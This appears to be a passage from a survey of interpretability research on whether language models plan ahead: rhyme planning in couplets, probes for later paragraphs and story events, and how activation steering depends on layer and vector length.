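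Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method that works without transcoders. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For ten groups of rhyming words, they collected first lines ending in each group and averaged the hidden states at one token. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", they added

$$v = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}})$$

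at either the last word of the first line or the line break. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, usually in low layers. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct one. Maar and colleagues count this as successful forward planning.

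That is generous, because steering the last word in a low layer is close to replacing the word in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme has to use the first line's last word, even if it doesn't choose the rhyme until the end of the second line, so the intervention would also work on a model that improvises.

Their test of backward planning is more informative. They removed the last word from a second line that a model had written and asked the model to complete it without the first line. Any preference for words ending in "-ick" after "And stood for years, enduring every" must then come from the wording of the second line itself. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one.

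A line could pass this test without a plan, though. Suppose a model raises the probability of "-ick" words throughout the line, writes one as soon as it fits, and then stops. Because the line ends where an "-ick" word first fits, the words just before it would suit the rhyme even though the model did not choose them to prepare for it.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from looking at individual words in Gemma 2 9B. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally prefers "every trick", but steering it towards "-ain" makes it prefer "sun and rain". The two continuations already differ at their first word. The researchers found two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that explain most of this change. They ran the model without steering but gave these heads the outputs they would have had with it. The logit of "sun" minus the logit of "every" was −2.6 without steering, 5.48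 with it, and 4.61 with only the two heads changed. The heads therefore account for

$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} \approx 89\%$$

of the effect. In three other couplets, the figure was between 59% and 93%. The heads attend to the first line's last word and to the line break throughout the second line, but they usually affect predictions only towards its end. Feed-forward blocks in layers 30 to 39 then turn the rhyme information into particular words. This is backward planning over a few words, although four couplets are too few to show how common it is.

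The model's target also seems to be a sound more than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer a couplet towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering between rhyme groups was more effective.

They also tested articles, using questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale". Steering at the end of the question shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. In a smaller test, Gemma 3 27B had to write how many of seven keys were left after four were lost. Steering towards the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. Simply adding "is" to the prompt never made it write "1", so in this case the steering must have affected the planned number as well as the verb.

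### Readable at the line break, rarely used there

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ask where a model holds information about a coming rhyme and whether it uses the information there. They distinguish between a "planning-compatible representation", from which a probe can read the rhyme, and a planning site, where replacing the hidden state redirects the rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

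The researchers first tested linear probes on ordinary text, where the probes could predict the next few tokens to some degree, but eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each token was. The researchers then had the models complete 1,200 couplets and trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. This word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet a probe at the line break predicted it much better than probes predicted tokens that far ahead in ordinary text. It also did better than probes at later tokens in the second line, even though those tokens were closer to the rhyme.

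To compare models, Ma and Rui took the accuracy of a probe at the line break and subtracted the accuracy of a probe at the second line's first word. The difference was clear in the largest model of each family. In Gemma-3, it grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero.

These probes can't distinguish a plan from copied information. If an attention head at the line break happens to attend to "fright", a probe can read information about "fright" there even if no later computation depends on it.

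Ma and Rui addressed this with activation patching. They used pairs of prompts whose first lines end with words of similar meaning but different sound, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied a hidden state from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the percentage of such rhymes when they replaced the hidden states of all layers at one position.

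| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B has a planning site at the line break. In Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B, a probe can read the rhyme there, but replacing the entire hidden state barely affects what the model writes. Later tokens in these models evidently get the rhyme from the first line's last word.

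Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time shows the layers where the change happens. Patches at the rhyme word work well in the early layers and lose most of their effect around layer 30 of 62. Patches at the line break become more effective at the same depth and peak at layer 33, where 63% of completions take the new rhyme. Ma and Rui call this a handoff from the rhyme word to the line break.

The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each pair and layer. At layer 33, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the pairs, and the average of 63% is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. A steering experiment with ten rhyme groups and many more prompts supports the location of the handoff. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme 85–95% of the time, but in Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B it had almost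 no effect. The contrast between the models is well supported.

### Five heads that carry the rhyme

Ma and Rui looked for the components that carry information about the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching single attention heads had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word, and patched the top ones together. The first three heads put at least 95% of their attention on that word, but patching only those three did almost nothing. Patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions.

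A stricter test isolates the path from the rhyme word through these heads. The researchers first ran the "fright" prompt, replacing only the hidden state at "fright", and recorded each head's output at the line break. In a second run, they left "fright" unchanged and inserted only the recorded outputs of the five heads. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole hidden state at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did patching the feed-forward blocks at the line break.

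The 90% figure is imprecise. It comes from the same five prompt pairs, and the confidence interval for the recovered share extends past 100%. It was also obtained by patching five heads, the number that gave the best result. Patching 15 heads lowered the success rate to 32%, so the effect varies unevenly across combinations of heads.

A handoff can happen before the model has chosen a word. In the imaginary model from earlier, patches at "canteen" stopped working once an attention head had copied the word's sense elsewhere, and the same could be happening here. Heads that attend almost entirely to "fear" may just copy the word or its sound. That information would then guide the rhyme from a new position, but "appear" may not be represented anywhere until much later. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are stronger evidence of a plan in this respect, because they stand for particular words the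 model could write.

Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 27B doesn't depend entirely on the line break. The model still rhymed and planned well when they stopped later tokens from attending to the line break alone or the rhyme word alone, but performance collapsed when they blocked both. Patching shows that changing the information at the line break can redirect the rhyme, but the model has another route if it loses access to that position.

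### Model, scale or method

The location of the planning site depends on the model. Patching and steering both indicate that Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and that Qwen3 32B does not. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Maar and colleagues found strong effects at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, while Ma and Rui found almost none in Llama-3 70B. Within Gemma-3, however, only the largest model has the site. Tokenization can't explain the difference either. Gemma splits a comma and the following line break into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also split them and lack the site.

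Jacopin tested the Haiku finding on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a feature at the line break strongly affected only the next word. In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B wrote the last line of a four-line poem. The injected word opened that line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line still didn't end with the new rhyme. For example, "Around the beach he soon found out" begins with the injected word but keeps the poem's original rhyme.

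These features came from a search for directions that raise the logits of rhyming words, so the search could have missed features that represent a plan in another form. Jacopin therefore also replaced the whole hidden state at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, at every layer, with one from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The two hidden states differed, so this model also had information about the rhyme word at the line break, but it hardly used that information to choose the rhyme.

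Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same carrot couplet used with Haiku to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that directly promote a later word. Suppressing such a feature also had to change the next token, change at least one word in between and remove the later word. No feature met all these criteria, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. The difference from Haiku therefore isn't due to the prompt.

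The same small model did meet the criteria on some programming tasks. When it wrote code to sort pairs by their second element, a feature for the index "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that leads to it. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, so the "1" never appeared. Another example is less persuasive. A "2" in a formula for tetrahedral numbers is attributed to a first-layer feature at the word "find" near the start of the prompt. A hidden state that early is unlikely to contain any part of the formula, so suppressing the feature may have disturbed something else.

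Method matters more in the disagreement over backward planning, because Hanna and Ameisen reached different conclusions from Maar and colleagues even though both groups studied Qwen3 models. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while they tested the wording, which makes a small benefit hard to see. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so their test can detect weaker preparation, but it may also count lines that merely stopped at a convenient point. Both studies are compatible with models that prepare for a rhyme over the last few words, but neither shows that an open model organises a whole line around one.

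The two studies also differ on articles. Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", whereas Maar and colleagues report that steering shifts the article even in models with 1 billion parameters. Part of the reason is that Maar and colleagues made the task easier. Their prompts included an example of each article, and they kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer. They also counted any shift in the expected direction, while Hanna and Ameisen required the correct article without help. A steering vector that separates "elephant" questions from "whale" questions might also make "an" more likely directly, without any representation of the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tried to rule this out with a control for direct effects.

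Jacopin raises another problem with comparing models by steering, which is that steering may be stronger in some models than in others. Maar and colleagues multiplied every vector by 1.5, but in Jacopin's replication the unscaled vectors had a length of 4.0 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Hidden states may also differ in length between these models, so the difference in relative strength could be smaller than the difference in vector length. Ma and Rui avoid this problem by patching in a hidden state that the model itself produced, and they find the same contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the largest Qwen and Llama models.

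Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage models to plan backwards. A model that predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" as its next input, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. They expect reinforcement learning on a model's own text to encourage planning more. Maar and colleagues did find stronger planning in instruction-tuned models than in base models, but the instruction-tuned models also rhymed better in general.

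Gemma-3-27B would be a good model for testing whether the plan covers more than the rhyme. Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme, and their prompts already contained the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". If the model wrote the whole line after a patch at the line break, researchers could compare it word by word with the unpatched line and see how early the wording starts to lead toward the new rhyme.

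## How far ahead paragraphs and stories are represented

A rhyme constrains one word, usually less than a dozen tokens ahead. In a paragraph or a story, no single later word matters as much, so it is harder to test whether a model prepares for what comes later. Most studies of longer text therefore test for lookahead, which is information about unwritten text that researchers can read from the model's current hidden states.

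Lookahead is weaker than a plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense because it doesn't require the hidden state to affect the later text. It can also appear when the model has not prepared for that text. For example, a probe trained on many stories could predict ducks from a hidden state that represents only a pond. A convincing study therefore has to show that later text can be predicted better from the hidden states than from the earlier text alone.

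### Preparing for later tokens

Training rewards a model only for predicting the next token at each position, so it isn't obvious why its hidden states should contain anything useful for predicting later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful at later positions, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well. For example, after "Bob is hungry, but", a representation of contrast helps predict the next words and is still useful when the model reaches "closed".

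Pre-caching is possible because later positions can attend to earlier ones. An error at position $j$ therefore depends partly on what the model computed at an earlier position $i$, and training adjusts that computation too:

$$\nabla \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ is the model's weights as used at position $i$. The terms with $j = i$ improve the current prediction, and those with $j > i$ improve later ones. Wu and colleagues' "myopic" training leaves out the terms with $j > i$. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but it isn't trained to compute anything there for later use. The myopia gap, the difference in error between a myopic and a normal model, measures how much pre-caching helps.

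To check that transformers can pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task that practically requires it. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, and must output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0 \\ \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1 \end{cases}$$

A small model does best if it computes the sine of each number as it arrives, even though the current output never depends on that sine. With the switch on 30% of the time, a normal two-layer model had a scaled error of 0.003, while the myopic model had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero. A linear probe also found the sine of the current number in the normal model after its first layer.

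The gap was much smaller on ordinary language. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better), compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier positions at all. Most of the benefit of earlier text was therefore available without pre-caching. The gap grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, these models started from normally trained versions, so the gap may have grown because the larger ones were already doing more pre-caching before myopic training. All the training texts were only 64 tokens long, too short to show whether a model prepares for a later paragraph.

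In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for normal training and 3.29 for myopic training. The myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical links about as well as the normal ones, so pre-caching must help with something other than simple syntax. Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at one position, the model may also compute it at positions where it has no use.

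Rofin and colleagues then tested whether pre-caching explains lookahead in Gemma 2 2B. They removed single sparse autoencoder features at one token and compared the effect on the next prediction with the total effect on later ones. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to these maps than features that mainly affected the next one. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

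The result is less surprising given what a model might pre-cache. In one of the paper's toy tasks, the feature worth storing is whether the previous token was "A". This fact about earlier text helps with later predictions but doesn't indicate which tokens will come. A model can therefore pre-cache without lookahead. Breadcrumbs can also produce lookahead when the model does no pre-caching.

### Later tokens and later characters

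*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied lookahead in GPT-J-6B, a decoder with 28 layers, by copying a single hidden state from one text into an unrelated prompt and checking whether the model continued as it had in the original. For instance, the state at "in" from "Madison Square Garden is located in" should lead to "New York City". With a prompt optimised for the task, the method recovered later tokens with up to about 48% accuracy. Guessing from the preceding token alone gave 20% for the token after the next one. Accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer.

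These figures overstate how much of a phrase one hidden state contains. The method supplies the tokens in between, so the model already has "New" when it predicts "York". Pal and colleagues also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. A linear map from the hidden state, without the intervening tokens, was right only about a quarter of the time for most types of token.

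Dong and colleagues (2025) studied properties of a whole response rather than single tokens. They found that hidden states for the prompt predict the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps and the characters that a story will include, according to *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Dong and colleagues treated successful prediction as evidence of planning.

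Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these experiments to see whether models use the information. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. They then used a small neural probe at the last token of the prompt to predict which of four common animals the model would choose. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. Scores for the Qwen3 models ranged from middling to nearly 0.6.

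They then replaced the last token's hidden states, at all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to that animal, and most kept the original. As with rhymes at the line break in most open models, information that a probe could decode had little effect on the later word. The models could still use information from the story's first sentence.

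The wording before the animal also showed no sign of preparation. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious. Hanna and Ameisen caution that if a model represented its choice in several places, an experimenter would have to change all of them, and this intervention covered only one token. Llama 3 8B, the only one of these models that Dong and colleagues had also tested, responded more than the others.

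### Decoding the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover an entire paragraph from the hidden states at the paragraph break before it. They say a model is planning at some scale if information about content at that scale can be decoded before the model writes it, so by "planning" they mean a form of lookahead. Llama 3.2 3B wrote the texts from prompts that asked for an article or similar piece with a given title and list of topics.

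Their first method requires no training. They gave the same model a prompt containing only a start marker and a paragraph break, replaced the hidden states at the break with the saved ones in every layer, and had the model generate up to 128 tokens. For the second method, they trained a linear map from the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in the last 12 layers to a vector for the coming paragraph. SONAR, a separate model that converts text to vectors and back, could then decode the predicted vector into text.

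To score the results, they compared an embedding of each text with an embedding of the real paragraph:

| Source of the text | Cosine similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Hidden states copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| New attempt with all the preceding text | 0.82 |
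| Real paragraph, encoded and decoded by SONAR | 0.94 |

By this measure, the hidden states at the break provide about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens do. The comparison is rough because embedding models tend to overweight the opening words of a text, as Pochinkov and colleagues note.

As judged by a language model, the linear map produced a paragraph on a related subject, or closer, in 76% of cases, compared with 43% for copied hidden states and 51% for ten revealed tokens. But only 3% of its paragraphs shared details with supporting facts, compared with 15% for copied states. In one example, the real paragraph was about recognising what triggers a reader's migraines. The linear map produced a repetitive paragraph about managing migraine symptoms, and the copied states produced fluent advice about sleep.

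These scores don't establish whether the hidden state represents the coming paragraph or only the text before it. The hidden state at the break can draw on the article so far and on the prompt, which states the topic. The blank prompt and the five revealed tokens have access to neither. If an article has been about migraines for three paragraphs, the fourth is probably about migraines too, so a hidden state that represents only the current topic would easily beat the blank prompt. A better control would predict the next paragraph from an embedding of the earlier text.

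The same problem affects an attempt to decode an outline of the whole response from the hidden state at the line break after the prompt. About 54% of the decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately, but the prompt could have supplied the subject. Only 24% shared even minimal detail. For a text about the extinct human species *Homo floresiensis*, the decoded outline began with the discovery of small dinosaurs. The hidden state apparently represented something like a fossil discovery, but this small model either had no detailed outline at that point or didn't represent one in a form that a linear map could read.

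### The layers and the moment of the change

To find out which layers matter, Pochinkov and colleagues used two prompts that ask for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about polycystic kidney disease in the first prompt and monster trucks in the second. They combined the hidden states at the paragraph break from the two runs, taking the layers up to some point from one run and the layers above it from the other. They then copied the combination into a blank prompt and checked which topic the model wrote about.

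Changing the source of layers 0 to 25 shifted the similarity scores by less than 0.05. Layers 25 to 35, roughly 60–80% of the way up the model, had the most influence, shifting the scores by 0.15 to 0.25. There was another jump of about 0.1 at the output, probably because the top layer determines the first word. Pochinkov and colleagues don't name the model for this test, but it is probably Gemma 2 9B, which they use in their next experiment. The results cover 42 layers, the number in Gemma 2 9B, so the model can't be Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28.

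This figure comes from a single pair of topics. It also shows where later tokens get the topic from the break, which may be well above the layer where the topic first reached the break. Because the blank prompt removes every other source of the topic, the test can't show that the model relies on the break when the original instruction is available.

Pochinkov and colleagues then used Gemma 2 9B and 20 pairs of topics to test when the second topic becomes readable from the hidden states. They copied the hidden states of each token within ten positions of the paragraph break into a blank prompt and compared the resulting text with the second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break, and 0.65 after it, when the model had begun to write about the new topic. They conclude that the model mostly represents the paragraph it is writing and begins to represent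 the next one only at the break.

The low scores before the break don't rule out that the model already represents the next topic at that point. A hidden state from the middle of a sentence will tend to make the model finish that sentence, even if the state also contains information about the next topic that a trained probe might find. When Pochinkov and colleagues inserted a break five tokens early, however, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45. The model could evidently retrieve the next topic before finishing the first paragraph, and the break itself can prompt it to do so. The effect varied greatly between tokens, and the researchers say it doesn't hold in general.

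### Events in stories

The prompts in those experiments named the coming topic. Jung and colleagues avoided this by giving four models only the instruction "Write a long story". The models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, wrote 500 stories each. A language model then marked 23,355 main events across the 2,000 stories, about 12 per story. It labelled each event as internal (a change in a character's thoughts or feelings), social (a change in a relationship or social structure) or world-state (a change in the outside world), and an event could have more than one label. In a check of 30 stories, most human annotators accepted 92% of the marked events as main events.

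The labels make very different plots comparable. A betrayal and a reconciliation are both social events, so a probe only needs to predict what kind of change comes next, not the specific event. Jung and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from the end of each event, the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on.

They scored the probes with average precision. To calculate it, one ranks all cases by the probe's confidence, finds the share of cases with the label down to the rank of each case that has it, and averages these shares. If the only two social events rank first and third, the average precision is $(1/1 + 2/3)/2 \approx 0.83$. A probe that gives every case the same score has an average precision equal to the label's overall frequency.

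The probes beat this baseline for at least the next four events in every model, or about a third of an average story. This seems like long-range lookahead, but Jung and colleagues also trained predictors on embeddings of the text so far, without access to the hidden states. The table shows average precision for the next event, averaged over the three labels.

| Model | Probed layer | Hidden states | Best main text predictor | Constant guess | Events ahead with a significant gain over the constant guess |
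|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 22 of 64 (34%) | 0.701 | 0.611 | 0.472 | 1–5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 20 of 64 (31%) | 0.643 | 0.602 | 0.430 | 1–7 and 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 of 60 (60%) | 0.754 | 0.673 | 0.473 | 1–9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 21 of 40 (53%) | 0.656 | 0.575 | 0.466 | 1–4 and 6 |

Hidden states clearly outperformed both main text predictors only for the next event. For the second event ahead, their lead was 0.008 to 0.027 and no longer significant, and further ahead the text predictors sometimes did better. Most of the longer-range information is therefore no easier to read from the hidden states than from the story so far. Even without any information about the plot, a predictor given only the number of sentences and tokens so far scored 0.541 for OLMo's next event, well above the constant guess, presumably because different kinds of events are common at different stages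 of a story.

A hidden state depends only on the text the model has processed, so it can't contain information about the future that is absent from that text. The comparison tests how easily a simple probe can extract that information. The text embeddings came from a different model designed to represent text rather than continue it, so a stronger text predictor might match the hidden states. An embedding of only the last three sentences did better than the main text predictors for three of the four models, but still worse than the hidden states.

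The marked events were also close together, with an average gap of 344 characters, or a few sentences. By the end of one event, a model may represent the first words of the next simply because it is about to write them. The experiment is good evidence that hidden states contain accessible information about what comes immediately next, but little evidence that these models represent the rest of the story in advance.

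The best layers for this kind of lookahead range from 31% to 60% of the way up. Jung and colleagues chose each layer for its average performance over many distances, so a different layer might be best for the next event alone.

### How the horizon depends on the task

A story can continue in many ways, which limits how well any hidden state could predict the rest. In other tasks, the first step is right only if the later steps succeed. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared both kinds of task. They compressed the hidden states a model computes before its output into a short code, and measured how much information the code gives about each later token.

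For strings from a formal grammar, where most constraints are local, the code mainly contained information about the next few tokens, and the amount declined steadily with distance. For path-finding, the code also contained comparatively more information about later tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next one. This makes sense because choosing the first step of a path requires some information about where it leads.

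Jung and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied the horizon during chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps. They take the two studies to suggest that how much information about later text can be read out depends on the task as well as the distance. A model with a short horizon in free storytelling may therefore have a longer one when writing a proof or a program.

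### Steering stories towards social events

Jung and colleagues turned the probe for the next social event into a steering vector to test whether a direction that predicts events can also change them. They added the vector at one layer, at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the story. They set the steering strength as a multiple of the standard deviation of normal hidden states along that direction.

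Without steering, about 38% of the events in OLMo's stories were social. Each condition used 100 stories. Adding the vector at 16 standard deviations raised this share by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At 32 standard deviations, adding the vector raised the share by 26 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 33. A random vector of the same length lowered the share by 7 to 8 points, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. The number of social events per story changed in the same way as their share.

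The steering affected more than its target. Adding the vector at 16 standard deviations also reduced the share of internal events by 7 percentage points and the share of world-state events by 10. At 32 standard deviations, eight of the 100 stories had disruptive repetition, five had broken down and seven contained no events, though a story could be counted in more than one of these groups.

A change in the mix of events doesn't show that the model was following a plan. The vector acts on every token, so it may make the model write more about relationships at each point. A test of lookahead would change the hidden state only at the end of one event and check whether the next event changes. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't establish that the direction plays a role in lookahead.

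The same procedure failed in Gemma, even though Gemma's probes predicted the next social event about as well as OLMo's. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, strengths of up to four standard deviations had no clear effect. At eight, adding and subtracting the vector both lowered the share of social events, and 22 and 29 of the 30 stories, respectively, broke down. At 16 and above, every story broke down. Random vectors of the same length caused no breakdowns, so length alone can't explain the damage. Jung and colleagues steered each model at the layer where its probe did best, which was at a greater relative depth in Gemma (68%) than in OLMo (42%). The experiment doesn't show whether the failure comes from the model, the direction or the layer.

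## Where steering changes meaning

Several groups have added vectors at many depths and measured how the meaning of the output changes. Their results mostly don't support the assumption that a model is easiest to influence where its hidden states are easiest to read. Jung and colleagues had earlier relied on this assumption when they chose the layer for their story vectors, using the one where a probe predicted social events best.

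### From contrasting texts to a vector

To make a steering vector, a researcher saves one hidden state per text at a chosen layer, then subtracts the average for texts that lack some quality ($-$) from the average for texts that have it ($+$):

$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. If two cheerful texts give $(4,1)$ and $(6,3)$, and two gloomy ones give $(1,2)$ and $(3,0)$, the averages are $(5,2)$ and $(2,1)$, and their difference is $v = (3,1)$. With a multiplier of 2, steering adds $(6,2)$ during generation, so a hidden state of $(10,4)$ becomes $(16,6)$, which the next layer takes as input.

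*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the activations of one text from those of another and adds the difference to the model's activations. Adding "Love" minus "Hate" made a model continue "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In another example, adding "Love" minus a blank text left the continuation as insulting as before. Subtracting a close opposite probably removes more of what is unrelated to affection than subtracting a blank text does.

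Later methods control the contrast more carefully. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) steers from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". It prompts the model to guess a word from clues. The clues "money, finance, teller, account" point to "bank", while "money, finance, bonds, reserve" point to "treasury". The shared clues cancel out in the subtraction. It also discards word pairs if a linear probe near the top of the model can't tell their two sets of clues apart. Without this filter, the average steering score fell from 1.28 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 2.

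A vector made from one pair of words is fairly specific to its source word. The vectors from five source words to the same target had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Averaging them raised the score to 1.46, and the average also had some effect on related words that the researchers had left out of it.

### Length and depth

Hidden states usually get longer as layers add to them. If they have a length of 20 at a low layer and 200 at a high one, a steering vector of length 5 is 25% of the first and 2.5% of the second. Adding this vector at one layer at a time could therefore have less effect at higher layers, even if all layers responded equally to changes of the same relative size.

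One remedy is to set the strength as a share $s$ of the hidden state's length:

$$h' = h + s\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

With $s = 0.12$, this adds a vector of length 2.4 at the low layer and 24 at the high one. The two changes may still not be equivalent. If the high layer's hidden states share one large component and differ from text to text by only about 10, a change of 24 is far outside the normal range. Jung and colleagues instead measured strength against the normal variation along the steering direction. This addresses the problem but can rank the layers differently.

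Researchers can also try several strengths at every layer and report the best combination, as *AutoLexSteer* did to choose its settings. That combination is useful to an engineer, but on its own it doesn't show how much of its success comes from the layer rather than the strength.

### Early vectors at layer 20 of GPT-2 XL

Turner and colleagues tested whether a steering vector owes its effect to the layers that process the contrasting texts or just to the word embeddings. They used GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 is a sum:

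$$v^{20} = v^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{20} (\text{difference in what layer } k \text{ adds})$$

Here $v^0$ is the difference between the embeddings. The researchers added vectors from different depths at layer 20, each multiplied by 10, and had the model continue "I think you're".

The full layer-20 vector produced abuse. The embedding difference had at most a very small effect, and one sample continuation began "a little bit of a liar". A vector from layer 2 made the text noticeably angrier, but some continuations were insults and others were compliments. Turner and colleagues concluded that the first two layers already contribute substantially to the steering direction and later layers add to it.

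Vector length is a serious confound here. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states in GPT-2 XL are much shorter in early layers, with a large jump in length between layers 0 and 2. The embedding difference may have pointed in a useful direction but been too short to have an effect at layer 20. The evidence also consists only of sample texts, without a score.

*AutoLexSteer* includes a better-controlled version of this test on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the clue-based vector with the difference between the two words' embeddings, scaled to the same length and added at the same layer. The embedding difference scored 0.43, and the clue-based vector scored 1.28. Tuning the layer and strength separately for the embedding difference didn't help.

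In one example, the model without steering completed "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury for safekeeping". The clue-based vector changed this to "bank for safekeeping", but the embedding difference changed it to "bank of the river", plausibly because an embedding doesn't specify which sense of a word is meant.

The comparison doesn't prove that the useful part of the vector is word meaning. The clue-based vector comes from the last token of a prompt that asks for a word, where the model may already be preparing to output "bank". The layers in between could contribute a signal for what to output next as well as the word's sense.

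An embedding difference can be effective when added at the first layer. In another GPT-2 XL experiment, Turner and colleagues made a vector for weddings at each layer and added it at the same layer. The first layer's vector was already effective, though it must consist of little more than embeddings. Added there, it resembles an extra word in the prompt that all the layers can process. An embedding difference added at layer 20 misses the earlier layers that normally process embeddings.

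### Where the sweeps peak

Experiments that steer models at different layers disagree about which layers work best. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, give photographs of faces to three models that accept images and add a vector for one of six emotions at the image tokens. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, steer the emotional tone of text generated by three models that accept text, audio and images.

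| Model | Property steered | Measure | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | weddings as a topic | completions with wedding words | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | one word to a related word | score from a language model | 11 of 32 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | one word to a related word | score from a language model | 8 of 28 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | honesty instead of flattery | score from a language model | 13 of 32 | 42% |
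| Llama 3.1 8B | refusal of harmful requests | score from a language model | 14 of 32 | 45% |
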